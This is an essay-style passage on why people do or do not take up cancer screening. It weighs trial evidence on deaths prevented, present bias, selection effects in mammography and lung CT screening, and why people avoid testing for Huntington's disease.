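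The days in the table need caution because the researchers calculated them by multiplying the length of follow-up by the relative fall in deaths. Sigmoidoscopy's 110 days, for example, are 2% of 15 years. But a 2% fall in deaths doesn't give everyone 2% more life. About 14.5% of the unscreened people in those trials died within 15 years, and 2% of that is roughly 3 deaths per 1,000 people. Even if each of those three people had gained the full 15 years, the average gain during the trials would have been only 16 days.

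The formula is also very sensitive to rounding. In a 13-year trial, changing the ratio from 1.00 to 0.99 adds 47 days. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2023) objected that the researchers used the ratio for women over 50, which was 1.00, when the ratio for women of all ages was 0.99. Colonoscopy's 37 days likewise come from a ratio of 0.99 at ten years. Using the 13-year ratio of 1.00 would reduce the gain to zero, even though the number of cancers prevented has grown.

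These problems affect the number of days but not the finding that most of the trials show no clear change in total deaths. Critics respond that the trials were too small to detect one. Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues (2019), in *All-cause mortality versus cancer-specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials*, point out that even the most common cancers each cause only 3% to 4% of deaths. A test that prevented a fifth of the deaths from such a cancer would lower total deaths by at most 0.8%. Using computer models, they estimated that a trial would need 40,000 people in each group to detect the effect of lung screening on total deaths, more than 300,000 for breast screening and 600,000 for bowel screening.

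In a trial the size of NordICC, chance alone can shift the difference in total deaths by about half a percentage point in either direction. That is almost nine times the difference in bowel cancer deaths found in the trial.

Longer follow-up helps only up to a point, because eventually everyone in both groups dies. In the simulated lung trial, the screened group had 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 people after 15 years, but there was no difference after 45. Yet by then the screened group had lived 195 more years per 1,000 people, or 71 days each. The modeled lifetime gain was 88 life-years per 1,000 women invited to breast screening, or 32 days each, and 41 life-years per 1,000 people invited to one sigmoidoscopy, or 15 days each. The modeled gain from sigmoidoscopy is about a seventh of the 110 days in the meta-analysis that the critics say underestimates screening.

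Stracci, Martinelli and colleagues (2024), in *About cancer screenings and saving lives*, add that many people in the invited groups didn't attend, while many in the comparison groups had tests anyway. In an American sigmoidoscopy trial, 47% of the comparison group had this kind of bowel examination. Stracci and colleagues also reject averaging the gain over everyone screened. They argue that nobody disputes that seat belts save lives, although most drivers never need one and seat belts don't prevent strokes.

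The seat-belt comparison is a fair defence of the phrase "saves lives", but it doesn't justify avoiding averages. Healthy people can't know in advance whether they will be among the few who benefit from screening, so they need to know the average gain. The average gain is also what justifies taking two seconds to put on a seat belt.

The argument about sample size is stronger. It shows that these trials would probably have found no clear change in total deaths even if screening worked as well as the models predict, but it doesn't show that the models are right. Heijnsdijk and colleagues assumed that if a test finds a patient's cancer, the patient is either cured or dies when they would have died anyway. That assumption rules out deaths caused by screening or treatment, which are the deaths Bretthauer and colleagues are worried about.

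A more direct way to look for such deaths is to count deaths from everything except the cancer in question. *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials* points out that if screening prevents cancer deaths but doesn't extend life, deaths from other causes must rise to make up the difference. In NordICC, about 15.9% of each group died of something other than bowel cancer. That figure shows no sign of hidden harm, but the trial could not have detected a few extra deaths per 10,000 people.

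Until much larger trials exist, the best estimate of screening's benefit to a patient is still the measured fall in deaths from the cancer, minus the harms researchers have observed. Those harms are small for bowel screening, so only a serious unknown harm would cancel the benefit. There is more reason to doubt the benefit of prostate screening, because treatment often causes side effects.

### Meaning to go and going

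Some of the people who ignored the NordICC invitation presumably didn't want a colonoscopy, but others may have meant to go. Power and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding intentions and action in colorectal cancer screening*, studied 2,969 Scottish adults aged 55 to 64 who had been invited for a sigmoidoscopy. They asked them beforehand whether they intended to come, then checked the clinic's records. Only 61% of those who said they would come did.

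People were more likely to say they would attend screening if they were less fatalistic and fearful about bowel cancer, expected the test to bring peace of mind, or thought they would regret missing it. But these beliefs were only weakly related to whether they attended. Those who intended to go but did not were poorer and in worse health, according to Newswise's *Poverty, Poor Health Might Influence Colorectal Cancer Screening Attendance* (2008). They also saw doctors more often than the others, so a general avoidance of doctors can't explain their absence.

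People often fail to act on their intentions about their health. Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, describes a review of studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47% of the people who intended to act did not, while 7% of those who didn't intend to act did. Many of the people who miss a test therefore already accept the case for it, and a better calculation of its benefits would do little to change what they do.

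If the obstacle is the effort of getting started, making the test easier should help. People can do bowel screening at home with a faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which detects traces of blood in a stool sample. *Effectiveness of Interventions to Increase Colorectal Cancer Screening* compared three approaches among 1,288 American Indians and Alaska Natives aged 50 to 75. Under usual care, 6.4% completed a kit. When the clinic posted the kit to people's homes, 16.9% did. Adding personal outreach raised this to 18.8%, but the difference from posting alone could easily be chance.

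Posting the kit did not change the benefit of the test, and it saved each person perhaps a trip or a conversation. Suppose it saved two hours. If everyone had weighed the test carefully, this would have changed the minds only of people who thought the test took less than two hours too much of their time. It would be surprising if a tenth of the group were that close to accepting. More likely, many of them had never decided against the test and hadn't got round to it. Present bias, which makes people give today's errand extra weight relative to later years of life, would have the same effect.

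Another possible explanation is that some patients under usual care did not know they could have a kit, in which case the parcel provided information as well as convenience. Of those who received only the parcel, 83% still did not return the kit, so convenience was not the main obstacle for most people.

Scotland's health service has removed that obstacle by posting a free kit to everyone aged 50 to 74 every two years, and about two thirds return it. *Increasing uptake of FIT colorectal screening* reports that 85% of people in a Scottish survey said they intended to return the kit, although people who answer surveys about screening may be keener on it than most.

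Robb, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural interventions to increase uptake of FIT colorectal screening in Scotland (TEMPO)*, tested two ways to get more people to return their screening kits in a randomised trial of 40,000 people. Some letters suggested a deadline of one, two or four weeks, and some came with a planning sheet that asked people to match a worry with a practical tip. For example, someone who kept putting the test off could decide to leave the kit by the toilet as a reminder. The table shows the share of each group that returned a usable kit within three months.

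| Suggested deadline | No planning sheet | Planning sheet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| One week | 66.0% | 67.9% |
| Two weeks | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| Four weeks | 66.8% | 67.2% |

The best result was only 2 percentage points above the standard letter, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.9. The planning sheet on its own seems to have put people off. Perhaps a list of worries made the test seem harder, or the extra sheet made the envelope easier to set aside. Deadlines had a clearer effect on speed. The two-week deadline reduced the share of people who needed a reminder letter from 44.6% to 40.0%. In a Spanish trial, *Effectiveness and Acceptability of Targeted Text Message Reminders in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, text messages also cut the time for 90% of the returned kits to arrive from 55 days to 48.

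Setting the appointment time in advance goes further, because the person doesn't have to book one. Robb and colleagues cite evidence that fixed appointments increased attendance for breast and cervical screening. But the person still needs a free morning and a way to get there, which a posted kit doesn't require.

Small effects can be worth having when they cost almost nothing, and adding the deadline takes only one sentence in a letter that the health service already sends. Robb and colleagues estimate that adding it to every letter in Scotland would bring in 39,000 more participants and prevent 23 deaths from bowel cancer in each two-year round, or about one death prevented for every 1,700 extra people tested.

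The deadline would do little about the largest difference in the trial. Among people who received the standard letter, 53% of those in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods returned the kit, compared with 74% in the richest fifth. Both groups received the same free kit at home, so access to the test can't explain the difference. A person who is ill or short of money may have more urgent problems that week, and someone with a serious illness may also have fewer years to gain from finding a cancer early. That person could reasonably leave the kit in a drawer, but a healthy person who does the same while intending to use it is making a mistake by their own standards.

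## Breast and lung screening and who turns up for them

Attendance at breast and lung screening is only loosely related to how much people stand to benefit, which can differ greatly between people of the same age. If everyone weighed the expected benefit carefully, the people with the most to gain would be the most likely to attend.

### Lung scans and the risk of the person scanned

The evidence for screening smokers' lungs with CT is unusually good. Between 2002 and 2004, the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) enrolled 53,454 Americans aged 55 to 74. All had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for 30 years, and former smokers had quit within the past 15 years. The researchers randomly assigned half to three yearly low-dose CT scans and half to three yearly chest X-rays. More than 90% attended. Aberle, Adams and colleagues (2011), in *Reduced lung-cancer mortality with low-dose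 computed tomographic screening*, reported 20% fewer deaths from lung cancer in the CT group, with a confidence interval from 6.8% to 26.7%. Deaths from any cause fell by 6.7%, a rare result for a screening trial, although Bretthauer and colleagues' pooled figure for lung trials showed no clear fall.

Over about six and a half years, 1.4% of the CT group died of lung cancer, compared with 1.7% of the X-ray group. According to *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?*, doctors had to scan 320 people three times each to prevent one death. Of the positive scans, 96.4% were false alarms. NELSON, a Dutch and Belgian trial, compared CT with no screening. *Lung Cancer Screening in Asbestos-Exposed Populations* reports that lung cancer deaths fell by 24% among men and 33% among women.

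Everyone in NLST was at high risk by ordinary standards, but some were at much higher risk than others. Kovalchik, Tammemagi and colleagues (2013), in *Targeting of low-dose CT screening according to the risk of lung-cancer death*, predicted each participant's chance of dying of lung cancer within five years. Their model used age, body mass index, family history, smoking history and whether the person had emphysema. They divided the participants into five equal groups.

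| Risk group | Lung cancer deaths prevented per 10,000 people per year | People with false positives per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.2 | 1,648 |
| Second | 3.5 | 181 |
| Third | 5.1 | 147 |
| Fourth | 11.0 | 64 |
| Highest fifth | 12.0 | 65 |

The scans seem to have prevented 60 times as many deaths in the highest-risk group as in the lowest, but chance probably exaggerates the contrast. The ASCO Post's *National Lung Screening Trial Analysis Supports Risk-based Targeting of Smokers* reports that 1,648 people in the lowest-risk group had a false positive, so the estimate for that group amounts to a single prevented death. If screening cut everyone's risk by the same 20%, the lowest-risk group would have had between 0.6 and 2.2 fewer deaths per 10,000 people per year, and the highest-risk group more than 8 fewer. That difference is still large, and it is due entirely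 to people's initial risk.

The benefit of lung screening differs less between high-risk and low-risk people when it is measured in years of life instead of deaths prevented. According to *Research Progress on Lung Cancer Screening*, Kumar and colleagues divided the NLST participants into ten risk groups and estimated how much longer each group would live with screening. Screening prevented about eight times as many lung cancer deaths in the highest-risk group as in the lowest (9.5 against 1.2 per 10,000 people per year), but the gain in QALYs was only two and a half times as large (0.028 against 0.011 per person, or about ten days against four). People at the highest risk of lung cancer tend to be older and to have other diseases caused by smoking, so they have fewer years left and are less healthy during them. Screening cost $53,000 per QALY in the highest-risk group and $75,000 in the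 lowest, both below the $100,000 usually considered good value in the United States.

### Who gets a lung scan

If people chose screening by expected benefit alone, lung screening would be about as popular as mammography. The table shows the gains per person screened, which *The aggregate value of cancer screenings in the United States* takes from earlier models, and the share of eligible Americans who kept up with each test around 2018.

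| Screening for | Days of life gained per person | Share who kept up |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 32 to 35 | 81% |
| Breast cancer | 11 to 16 | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 12 | 16% |
| Bowel cancer | 3 to 8 | 65% |

The gains come from separate models, and the breast figure is far below the 82 days that Sroczynski and colleagues calculated for Germany, so the ranking is rough. But no plausible correction to these figures would explain why people were four times as likely to keep up with bowel screening as with lung screening.

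Uptake has risen since then. American guidelines now recommend a yearly scan for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years and still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Burus, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *Lung Cancer Screening Prevalence and Changes in 2024*, found that 24.5% of these people reported a scan in the past year, 6 percentage points more than in 2022. The true share may be lower. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* notes that nobody has validated the survey question and people may count a chest scan that a doctor ordered because of a symptom. *Evaluating lung cancer screening disparities in an integrated healthcare system* found that in one American health system, about 1% of eligible patients a year, on average, had a first screening scan between 2015 and 2022.

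Age is the only respect in which uptake roughly follows risk. Uptake was 11% among people in their early fifties and about 33% among those aged 65 to 74. Insurance made a bigger difference. Only 6% of uninsured people had an up-to-date scan, compared with 19% of those with private insurance and 39% with military-related coverage. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics narrowed these gaps but did not remove them. Uptake also ranged from 13% in South Dakota to 38% in Massachusetts. Differences in how much smokers value their lives are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so much of the variation probably comes from what clinics and insurers do.

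*User Testing of Information Materials*, an Australian study, lists reasons that earlier researchers found for low screening uptake, including not knowing that the test exists, trouble understanding health information, living far from a clinic, lack of insurance and psychological barriers. For smokers, the psychological barriers may include stigma, since someone whose doctors have told them for years to quit may not want another appointment about it. The study also reports that nearly 90% of people with a history of smoking in the United Kingdom expressed interest in screening, but uptake there was 53%.

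Referral is also harder for lung screening. A health service can invite every woman of 50 to a mammogram using only her date of birth, but to find people eligible for a lung scan it has to know how much they smoked and when they stopped. Insurance claims don't record this in enough detail. Many eligible people may therefore never have been offered a scan, in which case we can't infer from their absence how they weigh the benefit.

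Research on what keeps people from being screened is also weaker than its volume suggests. *Factors influencing participation in lung cancer screening among screening-eligible adults* reviews 39 studies, of which 14 measured willingness to take part and only 17 measured whether people had a scan. The Scottish bowel screening study showed that many people who say they will take part do not.

The eligibility rule is a crude way to find the people with the most to gain. In *Lung cancer screening eligibility and completion among adults diagnosed with lung cancer*, Zanazanian, Chieh and colleagues (2026) looked at 111 Americans who had been diagnosed with lung cancer in the previous ten years. Only 58 had met the screening criteria at diagnosis. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who had already died, but it suggests that screening would miss many lung cancers even if everyone eligible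 attended.

### Women who start mammograms at 40

Many people who would gain a lot from lung screening don't attend. Economists have also studied whether the people who respond to official advice on breast screening are those who would gain the most from it.

In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues the main American screening guidelines, raised its recommended starting age for mammograms from 40 to 50. Critics protested, other organisations kept recommending 40, and women's behaviour hardly changed. *Screening and Selection* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) used insurance claims from 2009 to 2011 for 3.7 million privately insured women aged 35 to 50. The share of women who had a screening mammogram was 8.9% in the year they turned 39 and 35.2% in the year they turned 41.

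Women who started having mammograms once they were advised to had less cancer than women who had them without that advice. Mammograms found cancer in 0.84% of the women screened at 39 and 0.56% of those screened at 41. Those rates imply that, for every 100,000 women, screened or not, mammograms found 75 cancers at 39 and 197 at 41. If the women who would have been screened without the advice still had a rate of 0.84%, the extra 26,300 women screened had 122 cancers, a rate of 0.47%. Their cancers were also less dangerous. In-situ tumours, which are still confined to a milk duct or gland, rose from 11.6% to 17.9% of all diagnoses. The number of women with a false positive rose from about 10 per 1,000 to about 40.

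So far, people seem to be choosing sensibly. Women with a strong reason to worry, such as a mother who had breast cancer, may get screened early, and the rest wait until 40. But most women did not get screened even at 40, and without screening results it is harder to find out how much cancer they had.

Einav and colleagues used a model of how breast tumours start and grow to estimate how common tumours are among women who don't get mammograms. The model predicts how many women of each age have a tumour that a mammogram could detect. The researchers then subtracted the tumours that mammograms found, which left the number among unscreened women. By this estimate, women who went because of the recommendation were about as likely to have an in-situ tumour as women who never went, but much less likely to have an invasive one, the kind that can spread and kill. The women who followed the recommendation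 were also more likely to get flu shots and cervical screening, and visited emergency rooms less often. Cautious women may both follow medical advice and avoid things that raise the risk of breast cancer.

The difference affects what a recommendation achieves. The table shows how many deaths before age 50 would be prevented by recommending mammograms from age 40 instead of 45, depending on who responds.

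| Women who respond to the recommendation | Deaths prevented per 100,000 women | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| As Einav and colleagues estimate | 5 | $6.3 million |
| A random sample of women | 18 | $1.9 million |
| As likely to have cancer as women who go unprompted | 45 | $0.9 million |

The researchers warn against relying on the costs, which depend heavily on the tumour model. The comparison with women who never go for screening also calls for caution, because the estimates imply that almost no woman with an invasive tumour responds to the recommendation, which is hard to believe, and the confidence interval extends almost to no difference. The finding that newcomers have less cancer than earlier volunteers is much firmer, because it comes directly from test results.

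Kowalski (2023), in *Behaviour within a Clinical Trial and Implications for Mammography Guidelines*, found a similar pattern in a Canadian mammography trial that followed women long enough to measure overdiagnosis. Women who had the mammograms they were offered in the trial were healthier than those who did not. According to Einav and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the work, they smoked less, weighed less and had less breast cancer. Kowalski also found more overdiagnosis among the women most likely to have mammograms. These women may therefore get more of the harm from screening as well as less of the benefit.

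The Canadian trial is a disputed source for this second claim. Nurses examined the women's breasts before the women were assigned to groups, and *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* cites evidence that some women with advanced cancers were put in the mammography group because of what the nurses felt. That group began with about 10% more cancers large enough to feel, although the difference could be due to chance. Extra cancers at the start would later look like overdiagnosis, but they would not explain why the women who attended smoked less, so the finding about their general health is more reliable. However, only about 5% of the women in the trial refused mammograms, while about 60% of those in Einav's data did not attend, so the two groups of non-attenders may have little in common.

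The average benefit of mammograms for a woman of 40 is uncertain. Einav and colleagues cite an estimate by Welch and Passow that ten years of yearly mammograms from age 40 would prevent between 0.1 and 1.6 breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women. If each woman saved gains 30 years, the average gain per woman screened is between 13 and 210 good hours, while ten three-hour visits take 30 hours. At the lower figure the tests are not worth the time, even without counting false alarms, which more than half of the women would experience. A woman with a strong family history can expect a larger benefit than average, and one with no risk factors has a reasonable case for waiting.

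### Why people put off a test they want

Some people who skip screening have decided it isn't worth it. Others want the test but keep postponing it, which economists explain with present bias.

Suppose a test involves 4 units of time and discomfort on the day and brings 6 units of better health later. A person with present bias counts everything in the future at half its value.

| Choice | Cost as the person counts it | Benefit as the person counts it | Net |
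|---|---|---|---|
| Take the test today | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Take it next year, as it looks today | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Take it next year, once next year arrives | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The person puts off the test today because its burden is immediate and seems to outweigh the benefit. Next year's test seems worthwhile because its burden is also in the future, so they sincerely plan to go. When next year arrives, the burden is immediate and they postpone the test again. Discounting at a constant yearly rate cannot produce this reversal, because moving the whole test a year away reduces the present value of its burden and its benefit in the same proportion.

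The usual formula separates the two kinds of impatience:

*value today = payoff now + β × (δ × payoff next year + δ² × payoff the year after + …)*

Here *δ* is the ordinary yearly discount factor and *β* is the extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. The example sets *β* to one half and, for simplicity, *δ* to 1.

A commitment could stop the person from repeatedly putting off the appointment. Suppose they agree to pay a fine of slightly more than 2 units if they miss next year's appointment. On the day, going has a value of −1. Paying the fine and planning to go a year later has a value slightly below −2 + 1 = −1, so they go. They would agree to the fine today because they already intend to keep the appointment.

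It also matters whether people foresee their own delays. Suppose the test brings 10 units instead of 6. Going today is now worth 5 − 4 = 1, but going next year looks better, at 5 − 2 = 3. Someone who trusts their plan to go next year will wait, and may do so every year, which economists call naivety. Someone who knows they will feel the same way next year will see that the choice is between now and never, and will go now.

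Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, developed a way to estimate present bias and naivety from people's choices, and applied it to women's decisions about mammograms. They used the share of women in each set of circumstances who had a mammogram to infer how attractive the test looked to them. They combined this with the chances of good or bad health in later years to estimate the dislike of the test, the *β*, the *δ* and the degree of naivety that together best reproduced the women's choices. They found evidence of both present bias and naivety.

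Very different motives can lead to the same choice. The next table compares the present-biased woman with two women who weigh the future fully. One dislikes mammograms so much that she counts the unpleasantness as a loss of 7 units, and the other believes they work only half as well as they do.

| | Net value of going today | Net value if the test became a third more beneficial | Next year's test, as it looks today |
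|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 3 − 4 = −1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | +1 |
| Strong dislike | 6 − 7 = −1 | 8 − 7 = +1 | −1 |
| Doubt about the benefit | 3 − 4 = −1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | −1 |

Economists can't tell the three women apart from a record that they all stayed at home. They can partly do so if something changes how much a woman will gain later without changing how unpleasant the appointment is now. The woman who dislikes the test should respond more strongly to the extra gain than the present-biased one. Such circumstances are hard to find. A family history of breast cancer, for instance, raises the benefit of a mammogram but may also make the appointment more frightening. Even a perfect example would not separate present bias from doubt.

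Unlike a woman who simply dislikes mammograms, a present-biased woman intends to go next year. Attendance records don't include intentions, so Fang and Wang's estimates depend on assumptions that their data cannot fully check. The Scottish study recorded both intentions and attendance, which makes it in some ways more direct evidence. The gap it found between the two fits present bias, although illness or a change of shift at work could produce the same gap. A better test would be to offer people a way to commit themselves, such as a deposit they lose if they miss the appointment, because someone who simply dislikes mammograms would have no reason to accept.

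### People who expect a shorter life

A person may also skip a test because they don't expect to live long enough to benefit. In *Perceived life expectancy and colorectal cancer screening intentions and behaviour*, Dodd, Kobayashi and von Wagner (2019) used a 2015 survey that asked people aged 60 to 70 in England what age they thought they would live to. The health service there posted a stool test for bowel cancer every two years.

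| Expected age at death | Had ever done the test | Had done it at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 75% | 78% |
| 80 to 89 | 82% | 84% |
| 90 or over | 82% | 91% |

The last column covers only people who answered a question about repeat kits, so its figures can be higher than those for ever having done the test. After adjusting for age, smoking, social grade and other differences, Dodd and colleagues found that the odds of repeating the test were 2.55 times as high among people who expected to reach 90 as among those who expected to die before 80. The interval runs from 1.04 to 6.30, so the true difference could be tiny or very large. They found no clear difference in whether people had ever done the test or intended to do the next one. They cite two earlier studies with similar results, one of bowel screening in England and one of mammography in Europe and Israel. These results don't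 prove that pessimism keeps people away from screening, since poor health could make people both more pessimistic and less likely to take part.

Declining would often be reasonable if the expectation were correct, because the harms of screening come soon but most of the benefit comes years later. In the NordICC colonoscopy trial, the invited group's advantage took six years to appear. Suppose a test prevents a death from bowel cancer ten years from now. A healthy person might have an 80% chance of being alive then, with 12 more years to live, so the test would add 9.6 years on average. For someone with serious heart disease, the figures might be 30% and 5 years, or 1.5 years on average. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same test can be worth about six times as much to one person as to another with the same risk of bowel cancer. For this reason, the American College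 of Physicians advises against bowel screening for people with less than ten years to live.

Most of the pessimists in the English survey would probably not have met that condition. A 62-year-old who expects to die at 78 still has 16 years left, long enough to benefit from screening. Many people also estimate how long they will live from a parent's age at death or from how they feel that month, although Dodd and colleagues cite evidence that people over 50 in England predict their own survival fairly well on the whole.

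A smoker's reason to have a lung scan depends as much on how he expects to die as on when. A 60-year-old smoker who expects to die of heart failure at 72 has little reason to have one. If he instead expects to die at 72 because lung cancer killed his father at that age, he has more reason than almost anyone to go, since the scan might prevent that death.

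## Avoiding tests for fear of the result

People may also skip a test because they do not want to know the result. Standard decision theory does not account for this motive. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and credits Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson and L. J. Savage with similar arguments before Good.

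Someone who has seen a test result can still do whatever they would have done without it. They will do something different only if the result makes that look better. Averaged over all the possible results, the informed choice is therefore at least as good as the uninformed one:

*average over the results of (value of the best choice given that result) ≥ value of the best choice without any result*

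The two sides are equal only if the same choice is best whatever the result.

Suppose a person has a 10% chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 10 units to someone with the disease and −2 units to someone without it. Without a test, treatment is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2, or −0.8, so the person does nothing and gets 0. A free, perfectly accurate test lets them take the treatment only if they are ill, which is worth 0.1 × 10, or 1. A test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity is still worth 0.71. A test too unreliable to act on is worth nothing, but it does no harm, because the person can ignore it.

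Anyone who refuses a free test must therefore be making a mistake or be in a situation that the theorem doesn't cover. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the theorem's assumptions and the people who showed that it can fail without them. The theorem assumes that the person has definite probabilities, not a vague range, and that their choice doesn't change the chance that they are ill. Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that other people's reactions can also make information harmful. An insurer might raise premiums after a bad genetic result, for example.

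The person must also be able to count on a sensible response to the result. Vinay Prasad, for example, refused a free whole-body MRI because he expects doctors to treat tumours they would do better to leave alone.

The proof also assumes that the value of each outcome depends only on what the person does and whether they are ill, so it leaves out years of hope or dread beforehand. Some people clearly do care about those years. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) reports that James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that the results left out apolipoprotein E, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. Watson could have learned that result at no extra cost, because his genome was being sequenced anyway.

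### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that causes involuntary movements, impaired thinking and psychiatric problems. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually falls ill. A blood test introduced in 1993 shows who carries it.

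In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) investigated why so few people take this test. They used a study of 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined. Over about ten years, roughly 7% took it, and only 5% took it before symptoms appeared.

Inconvenience is a poor explanation for why participants avoided the test. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and the counselling that most clinics required perhaps doubled the cost. Participants came for interviews and a neurological examination about every nine months. They also let researchers analyse their DNA, under rules that kept the individual results from everyone, including the participants. When they joined, 60% said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason for not taking the test, compared with 20% for money and 8%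 for time.

Some people may have feared losing their insurance, since many who took the test paid for it themselves, probably to keep the result private. But Canadians had much less reason to worry about insurance, and their testing rate was only slightly higher, at 7% compared with 5%.

People who had not taken the test also planned their lives as if they were healthy. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each event was in a year than among people who knew they did not carry the gene. "Strong signs" means symptoms that implied a more than 90% chance of carrying it.

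| Event in the past year | Untested, no signs | Untested, strong signs | Know they carry the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | −0.7 | +3.2 | +5.8 |
| Major change in finances | +0.2 | +1.2 | +15.8 |
| Change in recreation | −4.8 | +1.0 | +11.7 |
| Divorce, if married | +0.8 | +0.7 | +4.3 |
| Pregnancy (own or partner's), under 40 | +6.2 | +6.0 | +20.0 |

If people planned for a 50% risk, their figures should fall about halfway between zero and the last column. For people with no signs, the figures for retirement and recreation are clearly below that. The other three are too imprecise to tell, especially pregnancy, which has a small sample. The result is also well below halfway when all the events are pooled: untested people with no signs differed from known non-carriers by −0.6 points, give or take about 3, while known carriers differed by 10.2.

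Their stated beliefs were optimistic too. Doctors rated each participant's signs of the disease but did not share the ratings. Among untested people whose doctor was more than 99% confident that they had the disease, the average estimate of their own risk was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying the gene. Huntington's affects the mind as well as movement, so this optimism could partly be a symptom, as the title of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* suggests. Oster and colleagues respond that even among people with mild signs, estimates barely rose with risk. Still, the most extreme optimism came from the people whose judgement the illness was most likely to have affected. Impaired awareness is less likely to explain why people with no signs at all live like non-carriers.

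### Hope and dread as part of the calculation

Economists explain such refusals with anticipatory utility, the pleasure or pain that people feel now about what they expect to happen later. In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a version of expected utility theory that includes these feelings, and in 2003 Botond Kőszegi applied the idea to anxious patients.

Suppose a person has a 10% chance of having a disease that will cause no symptoms for ten years. During those years, worrying about the 10% risk would spoil the equivalent of 10 good days. Knowing they are ill would spoil 300, and knowing they are healthy would spoil none. Early treatment would give a sick person 150 extra days.

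| | Average days lost to dread | Average days gained from treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Free test | 0.1 × 300 = 30 | 0.1 × 150 = 15 | −15 |

The test is free and medically useful, but on these figures the person is better off without it.

The result depends on dread rising faster than risk. If dread were proportional to risk, a 10% risk would spoil 30 days. The test would then leave the average amount of dread unchanged, because relief for the nine people in ten who are healthy would balance the extra dread of the one who is ill. The 15 days gained from treatment would therefore make the test worth taking. Avoiding it is justified only if, besides caring about the future, people find the certainty of bad news disproportionately painful, as in Kőszegi's model, or feel less dread than their true risk warrants.

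Oster and colleagues argue that people at risk of Huntington's keep their dread down by believing that they are healthy. Their model, based on earlier work by Brunnermeier and Parker, has three stages. A person first decides whether to take the test. If they decline, they can believe whatever they like about their risk, but they have to plan their life accordingly. Finally they learn the truth. Optimism makes the waiting happier and the plans worse. Someone who takes the test plans correctly but can no longer choose what to believe. For a person who would otherwise believe they were healthy:

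*value of testing = p × (Ω − δ) − C*

Here *p* is the true chance of carrying the gene, *Ω* is the loss from planning for health and then falling ill, *δ* is the value of looking forward to a healthy future, and *C* is the cost of the test. If *Ω* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.4, then before subtracting *C*, the test is worth 0.05 to someone at 50% risk and 0.08 to someone at 80%. If *C* is 0.06, only the person at 80% would take the test. This fits the finding that people were more likely to take the test once signs appeared, even though there was no cure. If *δ* is larger than *Ω*, a person refuses the test even when it is free.

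The model can also explain why some people take the test once they have symptoms, when the result can tell them little. This would be odd if the test's only value were the information it gives. Among participants who acknowledged having symptoms, 30% had taken the test, and in another study 75% of people who noticed symptoms went on to take it. The result might still serve as proof for a disability claim, and they no longer had any hope to lose.

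Present bias could also make people put off the test, but it doesn't explain why they would expect good health. An expected-value calculation that leaves out feelings could justify their plans only if one kind of mistake were much worse than the other. For someone at 90% risk to plan rationally for health, wrongly preparing for illness would have to be at least nine times as bad as wrongly preparing for health. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and asked the same about having children. The answers split fairly evenly, which gives no sign of such a large difference, although the question measured only which mistake people preferred, not how strongly.

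### Whether it is reasonable not to know

Oster and colleagues conclude that people who avoid the Huntington's test are not making a mistake, because they value hope more than better plans. This assumes that people end up with the amount of optimism that is best for them. The researchers say that people need not choose their beliefs deliberately and may simply ignore signs of illness. But then nobody has weighed the comfort against the bad planning, and the harm from bad planning may be greater. The model also leaves out other people, such as a future child who would have a 50% chance of inheriting a carrier's gene.

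Another reply is that the dread of a bad result fades even though the disease remains. In the example, suppose the dread wore off after two of the ten years and spoiled 60 days instead of 300. The average loss would be 6 days, less than the 10 that an untested person loses to worry, and treatment would still add 15. Someone who imagines only the day of the diagnosis could easily overlook that the dread fades.

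There is little evidence on how often dread passes. Offer and colleagues planned to pool studies of how avoiding medical information affects well-being and mortality, but found too few data. The German MRI participants reported normal quality of life two and a half years after their scans, but hardly any had received news as bad as a positive Huntington's test. A carrier of that gene also still faces the first symptoms, so the dread may return.

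The case for not knowing is weaker for cancer than for Huntington's disease, because finding a cancer early sometimes leads to a cure. When Oster's participants were deciding whether to be tested, knowing about Huntington's could help them plan but could not prevent the disease. A cancer that is going to kill will also cause symptoms sooner or later. The man whose lung tumour a scan could have found at 63 learned about it at 67 anyway, so refusing the scan would have given him only four years of peace. Those years would be a benefit that the usual calculation leaves out if treatment could not have helped him, but far too little to justify refusing the scan if treatment could have saved his life.

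People with a family history of disease seem more willing to take a genetic test when they can act on the result. Oster and colleagues cite testing rates of around 60% for breast and ovarian cancer and 40% for bowel cancer, compared with less than 10% for Huntington's.

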